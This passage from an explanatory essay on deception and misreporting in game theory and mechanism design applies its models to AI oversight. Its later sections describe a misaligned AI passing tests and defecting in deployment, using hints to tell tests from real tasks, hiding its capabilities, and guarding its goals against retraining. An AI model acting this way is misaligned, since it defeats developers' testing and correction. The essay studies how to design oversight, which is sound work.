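| Row plays D | 0 | 7 |

Row is equally likely to be a simple player, who always plays U, or a rational one. In the equilibrium Ettinger and Jehiel describe, a rational Row plays U in the first round and D in the second. Column knows that, over the two rounds together, the simple type always plays U and the rational type plays it half the time. He doesn't know that the rational type's behaviour differs between the rounds.

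After seeing U in the first round, Column applies Bayes' rule and gives the simple type a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 2/3. The correct figure is 1/2, because both types always open with U. He then expects Row to play U again with probability 5/6. He does better with R whenever that probability is above 7/9, so he plays it. The rational Row plays D and wins 7, for a total of 12. If she had opened with D, Column would have known that she was rational and played L in the second round, and she could have won at most 5 in total.

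With the right figures, Column would have put the chance of another U at 1/2 and played L, and the rational Row would have earned nothing by playing D. But Column's mistake is hard for him to discover, because his overall frequencies are accurate no matter how many past games he checks them against. He could detect the trick only if his records separated first rounds from second rounds.

Ettinger and Jehiel connect this to what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behaviour by a person's character and overlook the situation. Column sees Row play U and infers what sort of player she is, even though any player in her position would have opened with U. Row has not lied, because her move has no accepted meaning. The move is still deceptive by Sobel's definition, since opening with D would have shown Column the truth.

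### Can a signal deceive once everyone has allowed for it?

In the book *Moral Mazes*, an executive admits that he and his colleagues lie all the time and wonders whether this counts as lying if everyone knows it. Philosophers have discussed the same question using fireflies, some of which attract prey by copying the prey's mating signal. In the essay *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, a firefly exploring a patch of forest finds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then predators evolve the same flash. A firefly that still responds in the old way is certain that a predator's flash comes from a mate, so it flies to the predator and is killed.

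Suppose the prey adapts its responses to the new facts. A flash now indicates a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, so a predator's flash raises the prey's estimate of the danger from 1/6 to 1/3. If a signal deceives only when it benefits the sender and makes the receiver's belief in the true state less accurate, this flash no longer deceives, because the prey now allows for the lie. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis agree that the flash seems deceptive but maintain that it isn't.

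Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett offer a way to resist it. They separate what a signal means from the information it carries, and take the meaning from the part of the game where sender and receiver want the same thing. Mates and prey both gain if the flash means "mate here", so that is what it means, and a predator's flash is false however well the prey has adapted. This explains where the accepted meanings that Sobel relies on might come from, but it shows only that the predator's flash is a kind of lie. A lie can leave a receiver perfectly well informed, as the analyst's forecasts do, so Fallis and Lewis could grant the point and still deny that the flash deceives.

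A reader of the essay raised a more damaging objection in a comment. A seeker is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, south, east or west, and she meets a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, and the rest want to send her the opposite way. Everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker now gives south a probability of 2/3 and north a probability of 1/3, so she walks south. Her belief in the true location has risen from 1/4 to 1/3, yet the witness has misdirected her as badly as possible. Checking only whether she thinks the true state is more likely misses the lie's effect on her other beliefs.

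Sobel's definition works well here because it compares a message with the others the sender could have used. Had the witness said "north", the seeker would have given north a probability of 2/3. Saying "south" lowers that to 1/3 and shifts the difference to a false location, so it is deceptive even though the seeker expected a third of witnesses to lie. By the same test, the analyst with lying costs doesn't deceive an investor who corrects her forecasts, because he learns θ exactly. Deception occurs in equilibrium when honest and dishonest senders use the same message and the dishonest ones could have sent a more revealing one.

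The firefly case is less clear. If a predator can only flash or stay dark, and all predators flash, then darkness would convince the prey that no predator was there. Staying dark would not bring the prey closer to the truth, so Sobel's definition does not count the flash as deceptive. If the predator could also produce a pattern of light that revealed what it was, the flash would count as deceptive. The prey gets eaten in both cases, so it seems strange for the answer to depend on whether that other pattern is available.

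The answer can also depend on how one divides the possibilities. In an example from another comment on the essay, 49 per cent of people are good and truthful, 49 per cent are evil and truthful, and 2 per cent are evil liars. A stranger who says "I'm good" is good with probability 96 per cent. If the only states are "good" and "evil", the liar has deceived by Sobel's test, since admitting to being evil would have revealed the truth. If "evil liar" is a separate state, the liar has not deceived, because only truthful people ever admit to being evil and so no message would reveal that state. It seems better to use the division that matters to the listener, who presumably wants to know whether the stranger is good, but the definition doesn't require this.

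Cailin O'Connor, another philosopher whom the essay quotes, suggests that our judgements of what is deceptive may not rest on a single neat concept. The disagreement among economists supports this. Kartik and colleagues understand deception as causing and exploiting false beliefs, and count a belief as false only if it doesn't fit the sender's actual policy. By that standard, nobody can deceive a player whose beliefs are in equilibrium. They don't count a poker bluff as deception, because it exploits an opponent's imprecise belief rather than an incorrect one. Sobel calls the same bluff deceptive, although every competent player knows that opponents bluff and allows for it.

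## Why might an agent tell the truth now in order to lie later?

The hostile witness who sends a seeker the wrong way risks nothing, because the two will never meet again. If the seeker needed directions several times and could check each answer afterwards, the witness might do better to answer truthfully at first. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel 1985) models relationships of this kind, in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives he doesn't know, and can judge her reliability only by what she does. Even an adviser with bad intentions therefore has a reason to give accurate and valuable information for a while, until she can gain more by using his trust to deceive him.

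### Two rounds with a possible enemy

Suppose a client must guess twice whether a price will rise or fall, and both outcomes are equally likely each time. A correct first guess earns him 1, and a correct second guess earns him 5. His adviser knows the answer both times. With probability 0.6 she is a friend, who wants him to be right and always tells the truth. Otherwise she is an enemy, who gains the same amount whenever he guesses wrong. After each round he sees what the price did.

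If an enemy lies in the first round, the receiver follows her advice, because she is more likely to be a friend than not, and she gains 1. He then knows she is an enemy and ignores her in the second round. His own guess is wrong half the time, which gains her another 2.5 on average, for a total of 3.5. If she tells the truth in the first round, she gains nothing from it, but he follows her advice again in the second and her lie gains her 5, so she waits until then to lie.

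The client can foresee all this and still be right to listen, because her advice in the second round is correct with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 for his own guess.

With stakes s₁ and s₂, an enemy who lies at once expects s₁ + s₂/2, and one who waits expects s₂. Waiting is better when

s₂ > 2s₁

The later stake has to be more than twice the earlier one because an exposed enemy still wins half of it on average through the client's bad luck, so his trust is worth only the other half to her. If she values a gain in the second round at only a fraction δ of the same gain today, the condition becomes δs₂ > 2s₁. With stakes of 1 and 5, she waits only if δ is above 0.4. The same condition applies if δ is the probability that there will be a second round.

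The rule extends to longer relationships. Compared with leaving the client to guess for himself, an enemy loses half the stake in every round where she helps him and gains half the stake in the round where she finally lies. She does best to lie in the round whose stake exceeds the sum of all earlier stakes by the most. If a round worth 5 follows three rounds worth 1 each, she waits for it, but if it follows five such rounds, she lies in the first round. A long series of small but real favours can therefore expose an enemy early, because she would have to do all of them before reaching the large stake.

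### When friends are rare or make mistakes

Waiting works less well if the client is already suspicious. If the adviser is a friend with probability only 0.4 and every enemy waited, the second piece of advice would be wrong 60 per cent of the time, and the client would do the opposite of what she said. In equilibrium, one third of enemies lie at once and the rest wait. A truthful first answer then raises the probability that she is a friend from 0.4 to 0.5. This leaves him indifferent between following her second piece of advice and doing the opposite, and he follows it with probability 0.7. An enemy who waits has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, the same as one who lies immediately. If the probability of a friend is below 0.25, enemies mix truth and lies in a way that makes the advice useless to him in both rounds.

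In the original example, by contrast, a truthful first answer doesn't increase his trust. Friends and enemies both give one, so the probability stays at 0.6. The enemy tells the truth only to avoid losing the trust she already has.

The example also assumes that friends never make mistakes. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a model of how people delegate to AI, treats the sender's honesty and ability as separate private traits, and that distinction matters here too. Suppose the probability of a friend is still 0.6, but friends misjudge the price one time in ten. If all enemies waited to lie, a wrong first answer could come only from a friend's mistake. The client would still follow the second piece of advice, so an enemy could lie twice and gain 6. In equilibrium, therefore, not all enemies wait: 12 per cent lie at once, and after a wrong first answer the client follows the second piece of advice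 80 per cent of the time.

According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), agents in later models usually follow the same sequence, first building trust and then destroying it by exploiting it. Their own model applies this sequence to an agent known to be hostile. A spy may have a source inside the target's organisation, but the target doesn't know whether she does. If she does, she leaves her information unused for a time so that she appears ignorant and the target acts more openly.

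Whether the patient enemy deceives the client depends on the definition, as it did with a poker bluff. Her lie in the second round is deceptive by Sobel's definition, because it lowers the probability he gives to the truth from 0.5 to 0.4, while honest advice would have raised it to 0.6. By the same definition, her true answer in the first round deceives him about her type, since a lie would have revealed it. But she does not deceive him in either round by the stricter standard of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, because his beliefs correctly account for her policy.

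### When the first round is only a test

A developer who tests an AI system before deployment resembles the client, except that the first stake may be zero. An enemy who advises on real decisions must give real help to keep her reputation, but a system that recognises a simulated task loses nothing by performing it well. In that case s₁ is zero, so the condition s₂ > 2s₁ holds for any positive later stake. If the system's goals conflict with the developer's, its best policy is to behave well in every test and then pursue its own goals once deployed. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment.

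Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, ask what changes if the AI cannot tell a test from the real task. In their model, the agent is an AI that is either aligned, meaning it wants what the principal wants, or misaligned. The task has a good action and a bad one. The principal cannot forbid the bad action, punish the agent for it, or know in advance which action is which. But she can see what the agent did in a test before she decides whether to deploy it, and if she doesn't deploy it, everyone gets a payoff of zero.

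Suppose a misaligned agent gains 4 if it takes the bad action in deployment, loses 1 if it takes the good one, and gets nothing from the tests. It would then rather not be deployed than be deployed and always take the good action. Chen and colleagues assume this preference as a worst case.

The principal now makes the tests look like the real task and removes the agent's memory between episodes, either by running separate copies of the program or by resetting it each time. The agent knows the rules of the game but not which episode it is in or how many came before. Economists call this imperfect recall. Software can be built this way for ordinary reasons. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of a medical system that looks for suitable blood donors and deletes what it has learned about unsuitable patients.

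Because all episodes look alike to the agent, its policy is a single number γ, the probability that it takes the good action in any episode. Suppose there is one test, and the principal deploys the agent only if it passes. A misaligned agent then expects

γ × (4 − 5γ)

where the first factor is its chance of passing and the second is its average payoff in deployment. If it always takes the bad action, it never passes and gets zero. If it always takes the good action, it passes but loses 1. It does best with γ = 0.4, which gives it 0.8.

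This policy is stable because an agent in the middle of an episode has no reason to favour either action. If the episode is a test, good behaviour leads to deployment, which is worth 2 to the agent. If the task is real, good behaviour leaves it 5 worse off. The agent passes 40 per cent of tests, so there are 4 real tasks for every 10 tests, and the odds are 5 to 2 that it is in a test. At those odds, the expected gain from good behaviour equals the expected loss.

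Philosophers and economists disagree about how a forgetful agent should calculate these odds. The method above puts the probability that the task is real at 2/7. A rival method puts it at 1/5, by first assigning probabilities to runs with one episode and runs with two, then treating the episodes within each run as equally likely. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen before the first episode. Both ways of calculating the odds support that policy when combined with a suitable rule for choosing actions.

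### Screening and disciplining

The uncertainty helps the principal in two ways. A misaligned agent sometimes takes the bad action in a test and reveals itself, which Chen and colleagues call screening. It also sometimes takes the good action in deployment, which they call disciplining.

With N tests, all of which it must pass, the misaligned agent's best policy in this example is

γ = 0.8 × N/(N + 1)

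The misaligned agent behaves better when there are more tests, because any given episode is more likely to be a test. But it never takes the good action more than 80 per cent of the time, since beyond that point it would lose more from deployment than it gained. It therefore has at least a 20 per cent chance of failing each test, and this risk accumulates over repeated tests. The table also shows the principal's average payoff, assuming that half of all agents are misaligned and that she gains 1 from a good action in deployment and loses 5 from a bad one.

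| Number of tests | How often a misaligned agent behaves well | Chance that it passes every test | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | −0.02 |
| 2 | 53% | 28% | 0.24 |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 0.43 |
| 10 | 73% | 4% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% | 0.50 |

If she deployed every agent without a useful test, and misaligned agents did as they liked, she would lose 2 on average. If she could see each agent's type, she would earn 0.50, and with twenty tests she earns almost that much. Chen and colleagues prove that screening becomes nearly perfect as the number of tests grows, whatever the payoffs.

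In this example she wants to exclude all misaligned agents, because she loses so much from a bad action that she would need good behaviour at least 83 per cent of the time. If she lost only 1 from a bad action, she would need good behaviour only half the time, and a misaligned agent that behaved well often enough would be worth deploying. She could then announce a long series of tests and promise to deploy any agent that took the good action in, say, 79 per cent of them. A misaligned agent would aim just above that mark, both in the tests and in deployment. As the series grew longer and the pass mark moved towards 80 per cent, her average payoff would approach 0.8. If she knew every agent's type and deployed only the aligned ones, her average payoff would be 0.5.

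This scheme works only if she keeps a promise that she would like to break. If she knows that misaligned agents behave well 79 per cent of the time, she would gain from deploying even those that fail. But a misaligned agent that expected her to do so would stop behaving well. If she can't commit, a misaligned agent can be worth nothing to her in equilibrium, and she earns no more than 0.5. She can earn that much with only two tests by always deploying agents that pass both, never deploying those that fail the first, and deploying those that fail only the second with probability 0.2. Misaligned agents then behave well exactly half the time. When she loses 5 from a bad action, she doesn't need to make a promise, because she doesn't want to deploy an agent that has revealed itself as misaligned.

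If the conflict is milder, tests can change the agent's behaviour completely. Suppose a misaligned agent gains 4 from the bad action and 1 from the good one, so it prefers behaving well to not being used. With three tests, its best policy is to behave well in every episode, including the real one. The principal gets everything she wants from it, but she cannot infer its type from its perfect record. The agent will also behave well only as long as it cannot recognise deployment.

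### Why forgetting matters

An agent with a perfect memory can also be unsure whether a task is real if the principal draws the number of tests at random. Suppose she chooses a number from zero to nine with equal probability and deploys the agent once it has passed that many. In the example with large losses, a misaligned agent takes the bad action immediately. Waiting doesn't improve its chance of misbehaving in the real task, and the real task might come while it is still behaving well. The scheme therefore catches it nine times out of ten.

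One time in ten, however, the principal draws zero and has to deploy an untested agent that she has good reason to distrust. She would rather break her rule and run a test. Misaligned agents can foresee that too, so the scheme fails. Chen and colleagues show that tests are worthless to the principal in every equilibrium if the agent remembers everything, the number of tests has an upper limit and she cannot commit. At the last possible episode, a misaligned agent knows that the task is real and misbehaves, so the principal will deploy an agent there only if she would have trusted it without any tests.

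An agent with imperfect recall can't tell which episode is the last. The principal can therefore wait until after the tests to decide, in her own interest, whether to deploy it, and still learn from the tests. Under this theory, a developer must either make the agent forget or commit in advance to deploying agents she has reason to fear, and both are demanding.

### If the agent can partly recognise a test

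*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* notes that this kind of testing depends on the agent being unable to distinguish simulation from reality, since otherwise it may hide its intentions until deployment. Chen and colleagues relax this requirement by giving the agent a hint in each episode about whether it is being tested or deployed. They find that screening still works with enough tests, provided that every hint the agent could receive in deployment also keeps appearing in the tests.

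If a misaligned agent behaved well after every hint, deployment would be a loss for it, so there must be at least one hint after which it sometimes takes the bad action. If that hint keeps appearing in tests, the agent will eventually take the bad action in one of them and reveal that it is misaligned.

Testing can take a long time to work if the agent gets hints about when it is being tested. Suppose the agent that gains 4 or loses 1 gets an independent hint in each episode, and the hint is right nine times out of ten. The agent now behaves well whenever the hint points to a test and gambles only when the hint points to the real task. With twenty tests, it passes them all 24 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent without hints. The principal would need about 200 tests to bring the figure back to 0.4 per cent. If the hints were right 99 per cent of the time, she would need about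 2,200.

According to a talk abstract on OxTalks, the University of Oxford's site for talks, results from a similar model hold even when the agent's signals about its location are arbitrarily precise. This is reassuring only if the principal can easily run many tests, because the number required grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − accuracy). Neither the table nor the theorem accounts for the resources needed to run them.

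Adding more tests will not expose an agent that misbehaves only when it sees a hint that never appears in tests. Suppose that in some share q of real tasks the agent sees proof that the task is real, such as a consequence that no simulation could fake. It can take the bad action only when it has this proof and behave well in all other episodes, so it will pass every test. Deployment is worth 4q − (1 − q) to the agent under this policy, which is positive whenever q is above one fifth. Measuring how often an AI system correctly identifies a test is therefore not enough to settle whether such testing can work. A system that is right 90 per cent of the time but never certain will eventually fail a test, while one that usually cannot tell may escape detection if it is occasionally certain that a task is real.

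The principal also needs tasks that are realistic enough to simulate, harmless in the simulation, and easy enough to judge that she can recognise a bad action. Chen and colleagues suggest that a proof of a mathematical conjecture is easy to check, but that valuable work requiring long-term planning may be hard to simulate and judge. They also leave out what happens after a failure. If a misaligned agent expects the developer to replace it with another system that has similar goals, it loses less by failing a test and so has less reason to behave well.

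*Friend or Foe* (2025) considers how to limit the harm from a misaligned AI without using tests to detect misalignment. An AI of unknown type reports probabilities to a designer, who adopts the decision rule that looks best given the report. A hostile AI can misreport, but only in ways that would not give it away. The designer limits the harm by controlling what information the AI receives and how much discretion it has, so the protection doesn't depend on the AI mistaking the real task for a test.

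## If rules that reward honesty can be designed, why does misreporting persist?

When a regulator equalises the adviser's fees, honesty becomes her best policy, at no cost to her client. Honest reporting is seldom free, because people with private information can usually profit from it and will reveal it only if they get at least as much in return.

### The price of an honest answer

A buyer wants one unit of a good from a supplier whose cost is either 1 or 2, with equal probability. Only the supplier knows his cost. Suppose the buyer asks him for it and promises to pay the amount he reports. If his cost is 2, he says so, because a lower figure would lose him money. If his cost is 1, he also says 2, because the truth would leave him no profit and the lie earns him 1. The buyer knows that every supplier will say 2, but she still pays 2 every time.

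The buyer can get honest answers in two ways. She can promise to pay 2 whatever cost the supplier reports, so that a low-cost supplier has no reason to hide his cost. Or she can offer a price of 1 and buy only from a supplier who reports a cost of 1. Under that second rule, a high-cost supplier would lose money by reporting 1, and a low-cost supplier would gain nothing by reporting a higher cost.

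If the good is worth v to the buyer, she earns v − 2 by paying every supplier 2. If she refuses the high-cost supplier, she buys only half the time and earns (v − 1)/2 on average. Paying everyone 2 is better when v is above 3.

| Value of the good | Her average gain if she could see his cost | If she pays 2 to both | If she refuses the dear supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
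| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

When the good is worth 2.5 to the buyer, she turns away a supplier who could make it for 2. Both would gain at any price between 2 and 2.5, but if she were willing to pay such a price, she would also have to pay it to cheap suppliers. Economists call a cheap supplier's extra profit an information rent, because he earns it only by knowing something she can't observe.

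A compromise doesn't help. Suppose she buys from a supplier who reports 2 with probability x, and pays him 2 when she does. A cheap supplier could then earn x on average by claiming to be dear, so she has to pay him 1 + x for the truth. Her average gain is

½(v − 1 − x) + ½x(v − 2) = ½(v − 1) + ½x(v − 3)

which rises with x if v is above 3 and falls if v is below 3. She therefore does best by always buying from the dear supplier or never doing so. In effect, his unit costs her 3, of which 2 covers his cost and 1 is the rent she must leave to the cheap supplier.

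This calculation covers only schemes in which the supplier reports his cost honestly. The buyer could also haggle, ask indirect questions, or use a scheme in which she expects him to lie. A theorem called the revelation principle shows that none of these would earn her more.

### Building the lie into the rules

Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, credit the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973 and to Roger Myerson and others in 1979. According to this principle, if any set of rules leads to an outcome when the agent does what is best for itself, the principal can get the same outcome with rules that only ask the agent for its type and make telling the truth a best policy.

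To prove this, let m(t) be the message that an agent of type t chooses to send under the old rules, and let g(m) be what happens after message m. Under the new rules, the principal asks the agent for its type and, if it answers t, carries out g(m(t)).

An honest agent of type t gets g(m(t)), as before. If it claims to be type t′, it gets g(m(t′)). It could have got that outcome under the old rules by sending m(t′), but it preferred to send m(t), so it gains nothing from the false claim.

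In the buyer's case, a clerk could fill in the supplier's form for him. Under the old rules, a supplier whose cost was 1 wrote "2". Now he tells the clerk that his cost is 1, and the clerk writes "2" for him. He gets 2 whichever cost he reports, which is the same as a flat price of 2.

The argument also holds for several agents, as long as each expects the others to be honest. Myerson showed in 1982 that it extends to agents who act after they report. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* applies this version to AI systems. The principal asks for the agent's type and then recommends an action, and the agent must have reason both to report honestly and to follow the recommendation.

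These two requirements must be checked together, because someone who wouldn't gain by only lying or only disobeying may still gain by doing both. Suppose an employee receives 500 for the journey if she says that a client needs a visit. If the client does need one, she earns a commission of 800 by going, so she won't stay at home and keep the 500. If the client doesn't need one, she won't lie and then make the visit, because she would spend the money on the journey and waste a day. But she gains 500 if she lies and then stays at home.

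The supplier has the same cost and wish for profit under both sets of rules, yet he lies under one and can tell the truth under the other. Whether an agent misreports therefore depends on the rules as well as the agent. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* applies this idea to AI systems. It counts as a report any behaviour before deployment that the developer can respond to, including test scores, interviews and track records. A system misreports if it presents itself as more aligned or less capable than it is, and it can do this without understanding the rules. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep those they don't catch, selection alone will favour systems that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

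The theorem's honest rules leave the outcome unchanged, so the buyer pays 2 whether the supplier lies or not. She learns his cost under these rules, but she has promised not to use it. One reason misreporting persists is that the principal may gain nothing by replacing it with honesty.

The theorem also guarantees only that telling the truth is one of the agent's best policies. At a flat price of 2, a low-cost supplier loses nothing by lying. The buyer can give him a reason to be honest by buying from suppliers who report 2 only 99 per cent of the time and paying 1.995 to those who report 1. A low-cost supplier then earns 0.995 by telling the truth and an average of 0.99 by lying, while a high-cost supplier would lose 0.005 by claiming to be low-cost. This costs the buyer very little, but only because she knows exactly what the two possible costs are.

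### Promises the principal can't keep

The proof assumes that the principal keeps her promises and that the agent cares about the rewards she offers. It also assumes that she knows which types are possible and what each wants, since otherwise the clerk wouldn't know what to write. Finally, it assumes that an agent that can claim to be another type could also have sent the message that type used to send. If any of these assumptions fails, the principal may no longer be able to replace a scheme that involves misreporting with an honest one.

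Promises are hardest to keep when the two parties will trade again. Suppose the buyer needs one unit this year and another next year, each worth 4 to her, and the supplier's cost stays the same. If she can commit for both years, she promises to pay 2 each year, and he can safely tell her his cost.

Now suppose she can commit only to this year's terms. If he admits that his cost is 1, she will offer him only 1 next year. By hiding it, he can make a profit of 1 in each year, so she would have to pay him 3 this year to get him to admit it. But at that price a high-cost supplier would also claim to have a low cost, make a profit of 1 this year and decline to sell next year. As long as she buys from both kinds of supplier this year, no price gets both to report their costs honestly.

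The buyer can still get the truth if she buys nothing this year from a supplier who reports a cost of 2, and pays 2 to one who reports a cost of 1. Her total gain over the two years then averages 3.5. If she pays 2 each year and learns nothing, she gains 4, so she is better off when the low-cost supplier hides his cost.

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, showed how much of the theorem still holds when there is one agent and the principal cannot fully commit. She can still ask the agent for its type, under rules that make telling the truth one of its best policies, but the agent may still sometimes misreport.

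The two-year example shows how this can happen. Suppose the buyer pays 2 this year whatever the supplier reports. A low-cost supplier always admits that his cost is 1, while a high-cost supplier claims a cost of 1 half the time. A supplier who reports 1 is then low-cost with probability 2/3. Next year the buyer can offer him 2 and gain 2 for certain, or offer him 1 and gain 3 with probability 2/3. Both offers give her an average gain of 2, so she is willing to offer 2, and neither kind of supplier can gain by changing his report. Any one supplier could tell the truth without losing anything. But if every supplier always told the truth, the buyer would offer only 1 next year to those who reported 1, and low-cost suppliers would start to lie.

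Doval and Skreta trace the difficulty to what the principal learns. In the schemes that Bester and Strausz considered, she can work out the agent's report from what she sees. Doval and Skreta instead let the agent report to a device that keeps the report secret and gives the principal only a belief about the agent's type. They prove that any equilibrium outcome can then be reached with an agent who tells the device the truth. In the example, the supplier could tell the device his real cost, and the buyer would learn only that costs of 1 and 2 were equally likely, whatever he reported. This requires that the buyer be unable to look inside the device, though she may well want to.

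A similar problem arises when two people share a decision. In *Posterior Implementability in a Two-Person Decision Problem*, Green and Laffont (1987) consider a case where both have gathered information about a possible joint venture. They exchange messages, but either can change his answer after hearing the other's. If both revealed everything they knew, they would often want to change their answers, so a stable agreement requires them to say less. Each divides the possible observations into intervals and reveals only which interval his own falls in, much like the adviser in the cheap-talk model. In *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, Evans and Reiche (2008) show that when the members of a group can pay one another, the revelation principle can hold without commitment, but not if two or more of them have private information.

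An AI developer that asks a system about its goals but can still retrain it is in much the same position as the buyer. If the system acts to preserve its goals, it loses by admitting to unwelcome ones, just as the supplier loses by admitting to a low cost. The developer could promise not to act on the answer, but if the system then admitted to unwelcome goals, the developer would have to keep a system it knew was misaligned.

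### Rewards the agent may not want

The buyer can pay for the truth because the supplier wants money. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* simply adds the principal's reward to whatever the agent already gains from its actions. In one of its examples with several AI agents, the principal loses nothing by giving rewards, and they can be as large as it likes. Information rents would then be no obstacle, because a buyer who could pay in points that cost her nothing wouldn't mind paying extra.

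This works only if the agent values the points. The same paper acknowledges that the preferences that emerge from training are often opaque, although it argues that commercial pressure will make AI systems more coherent, so that developers can describe their behaviour as pursuing some goal. But even a perfectly coherent system might care only about some result in the world. The principal could then reward its honesty only by giving it more influence over that result, which she may want to avoid.

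The problem is easier to solve when the agent is a company. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, model a regulator who cannot see inside a provider's AI system and wants providers that break the rules to choose to stay out of the market. Each provider pays an entry fee and chooses a licence, which sets the price it may charge according to how its system performs on test data. The regulator tries to design licences so that only compliant providers can expect to recover the fee. Singh and colleagues note that this assumes providers are rational and respond to expected profit.

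Even then, some requirements are impossible to enforce in this way. Suppose a system's error rates for two groups of people must not differ by more than five percentage points. One system makes errors in 20 per cent of cases from the first group and none from the second, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule. A provider that picks one of them at random for each case has an error rate of 10 per cent for both groups, so it complies. Its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what the two systems would earn separately. If that average exceeds the fee, at least one of the two unfair systems would also earn more than the fee. The regulator must therefore either admit a provider that breaks the rule or exclude one that obeys it.

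Singh and colleagues prove that licences can separate providers perfectly only if every random mixture of systems that break the rule also breaks it (and the set of rule-breaking systems includes its boundary). They point out that a checklist of several requirements will often fail the mixture condition, even if each requirement would pass on its own.

### When some lies are impossible

The remaining assumption is that an agent can send any message, just as every supplier so far could report either cost. In many settings, a person can get away with some false claims but not others. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle still holds in such settings. Their best-known example has three types of agent and a prize that only two of them should get.

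Suppose a company wants to fill posts abroad with people who speak a language at level 2 or 3. Applicants may be at level 1, 2 or 3, and all of them want a post. An applicant who crams for the test can perform one level above their true level, but not two. The company sees only the level they reach on the test.

| True level | Levels at which he can perform | Should he get a post? |
|---|---|---|
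| 1 | 1 or 2 | No |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | Yes |

If the company gives posts to everyone who performs at level 2 or above, applicants at level 1 will cram and get in. It should instead require level 3, which applicants at level 2 can reach by cramming but those at level 1 cannot. The right people then get the posts, but everyone at level 2 has overstated their ability. No rule under which applicants perform at their true level can select the same people, because it would have to accept a performance at level 2, which applicants at level 1 can produce by cramming.

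The company knows that anyone who performs at level 3 is really at level 2 or 3, so, like the investor who corrects for inflated forecasts, it forms no false belief.

The earlier proof fails here because of the clerk. When an applicant says "2", the clerk treats him as if he had performed at level 3. An applicant at level 1 can also say "2", although he could never have performed at level 3. The clerk would then get him a post that he couldn't have got under the old rules.

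Green and Laffont's condition for restoring the principle rules this out. It requires that if one type can pass for a second, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. Mathematicians call such a relation transitive. If the condition holds, a liar could already have done for himself anything the clerk might do for him, so the original proof still works.

Certificates that people can withhold but not forge satisfy the condition. Anna can pass for Ben if she holds every certificate he has. If Ben can pass for Clara in the same way, then Anna also holds all of Clara's certificates and can pass for her too. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* makes this assumption about AI systems, on the grounds that a more capable system can deliberately fail a test but a less capable one cannot pass it by pretending. The condition fails when people can get away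 with small exaggerations but not large ones, as in the language test. *Implementation with partial verification* (Singh and Wittman, 2001) suggests that the condition may be too restrictive for many economic problems, and studies rules that need not lead to truthful reports.

Another way to restore honesty is to separate the claim from the proof, as *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) does. In Green and Laffont's model, the same message serves as both. The company can instead ask each applicant to state his true level, which takes no effort, and then tell him what he must do to support his claim. Anyone who says "2" or "3" must perform at level 3 to get a post. An applicant at level 2 can now state his level honestly and cram for the test as before. One at level 1 gains nothing by saying "2", because he cannot perform at level 3.

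Strausz proves that the revelation principle holds in general once the rules specify both an outcome and the evidence the agent must present. This partly redescribes the problem, because applicants at level 2 still have to perform above their true level, although they no longer have to lie about it. A claim that only misreporting can produce a certain outcome may therefore not hold if the agent could have made a separate statement that nobody had to check.

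The principal must also be able to demand evidence, and she may lack that power, for example because of the legal right to remain silent, which Strausz mentions. Suppose a company wants to send employees with French diplomas to France and those with Italian diplomas to Italy, but each group would rather go to the other country. The company can do this if it can demand to see their diplomas. If employees may refuse, it still has to send the silent ones somewhere, and whichever country it chooses, the employees who prefer that country will stay silent. A penalty for silence that both groups dislike, such as a large fine, would solve the problem.

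### Honesty in a long relationship

The principle also extends to cases where the agent's private information changes over time. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) models an AI agent whose goals, abilities, beliefs and sources of information may change from period to period. The agent reports its current type, learns more, and then acts, perhaps unobserved. The principal can respond with rewards and by widening or narrowing what she permits the agent to do.

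Tian proves that any outcome the principal can reach in equilibrium is also reachable under rules that make it best for the agent to report honestly and follow its recommended actions in every period. The proof requires that, in each period, if one type can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. The new rules base each response on a parallel history of what the agent would have said under the old rules. Any plan of lies and disobedience that might tempt the agent under the new rules was therefore already open to it under the old ones, and it chose not to follow that plan.

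To get honest reports, a principal still has to give something up, and how much depends on how long the private information remains useful. The buyer who refused the expensive supplier gave up worthwhile trades to avoid paying rent, and a principal may similarly restrict an AI agent more than she would if she could see its type. In one of Tian's examples, where what the agent knows about itself today is less and less useful for predicting later periods, this restriction shrinks by a constant factor each period, so the principal has a reason to grant the agent more autonomy in stages. But if she can't see its actions, she may also need restrictions to keep it obedient, and these need not shrink.

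The theorem assumes that the principal commits at the start to rules for the whole relationship. The buyer in the two-year example couldn't commit even one year ahead, so she could get honest reports from everyone only by giving up trade. A developer would have to promise how it would treat an honest system through every later round of testing and retraining, and the system would have to believe the promise.

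## Which misreports survive when some claims can be checked?

Applicants in the language test could overstate their level a little but not a lot. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* assumes that AI systems can hide ability but can't fake it, and works out when an able system gains by pretending to be weak. In *Friend or Foe*, the principal can't verify any single claim the AI makes, but she knows certain totals, and the claims have to agree with them.

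### Ability can be hidden but not faked

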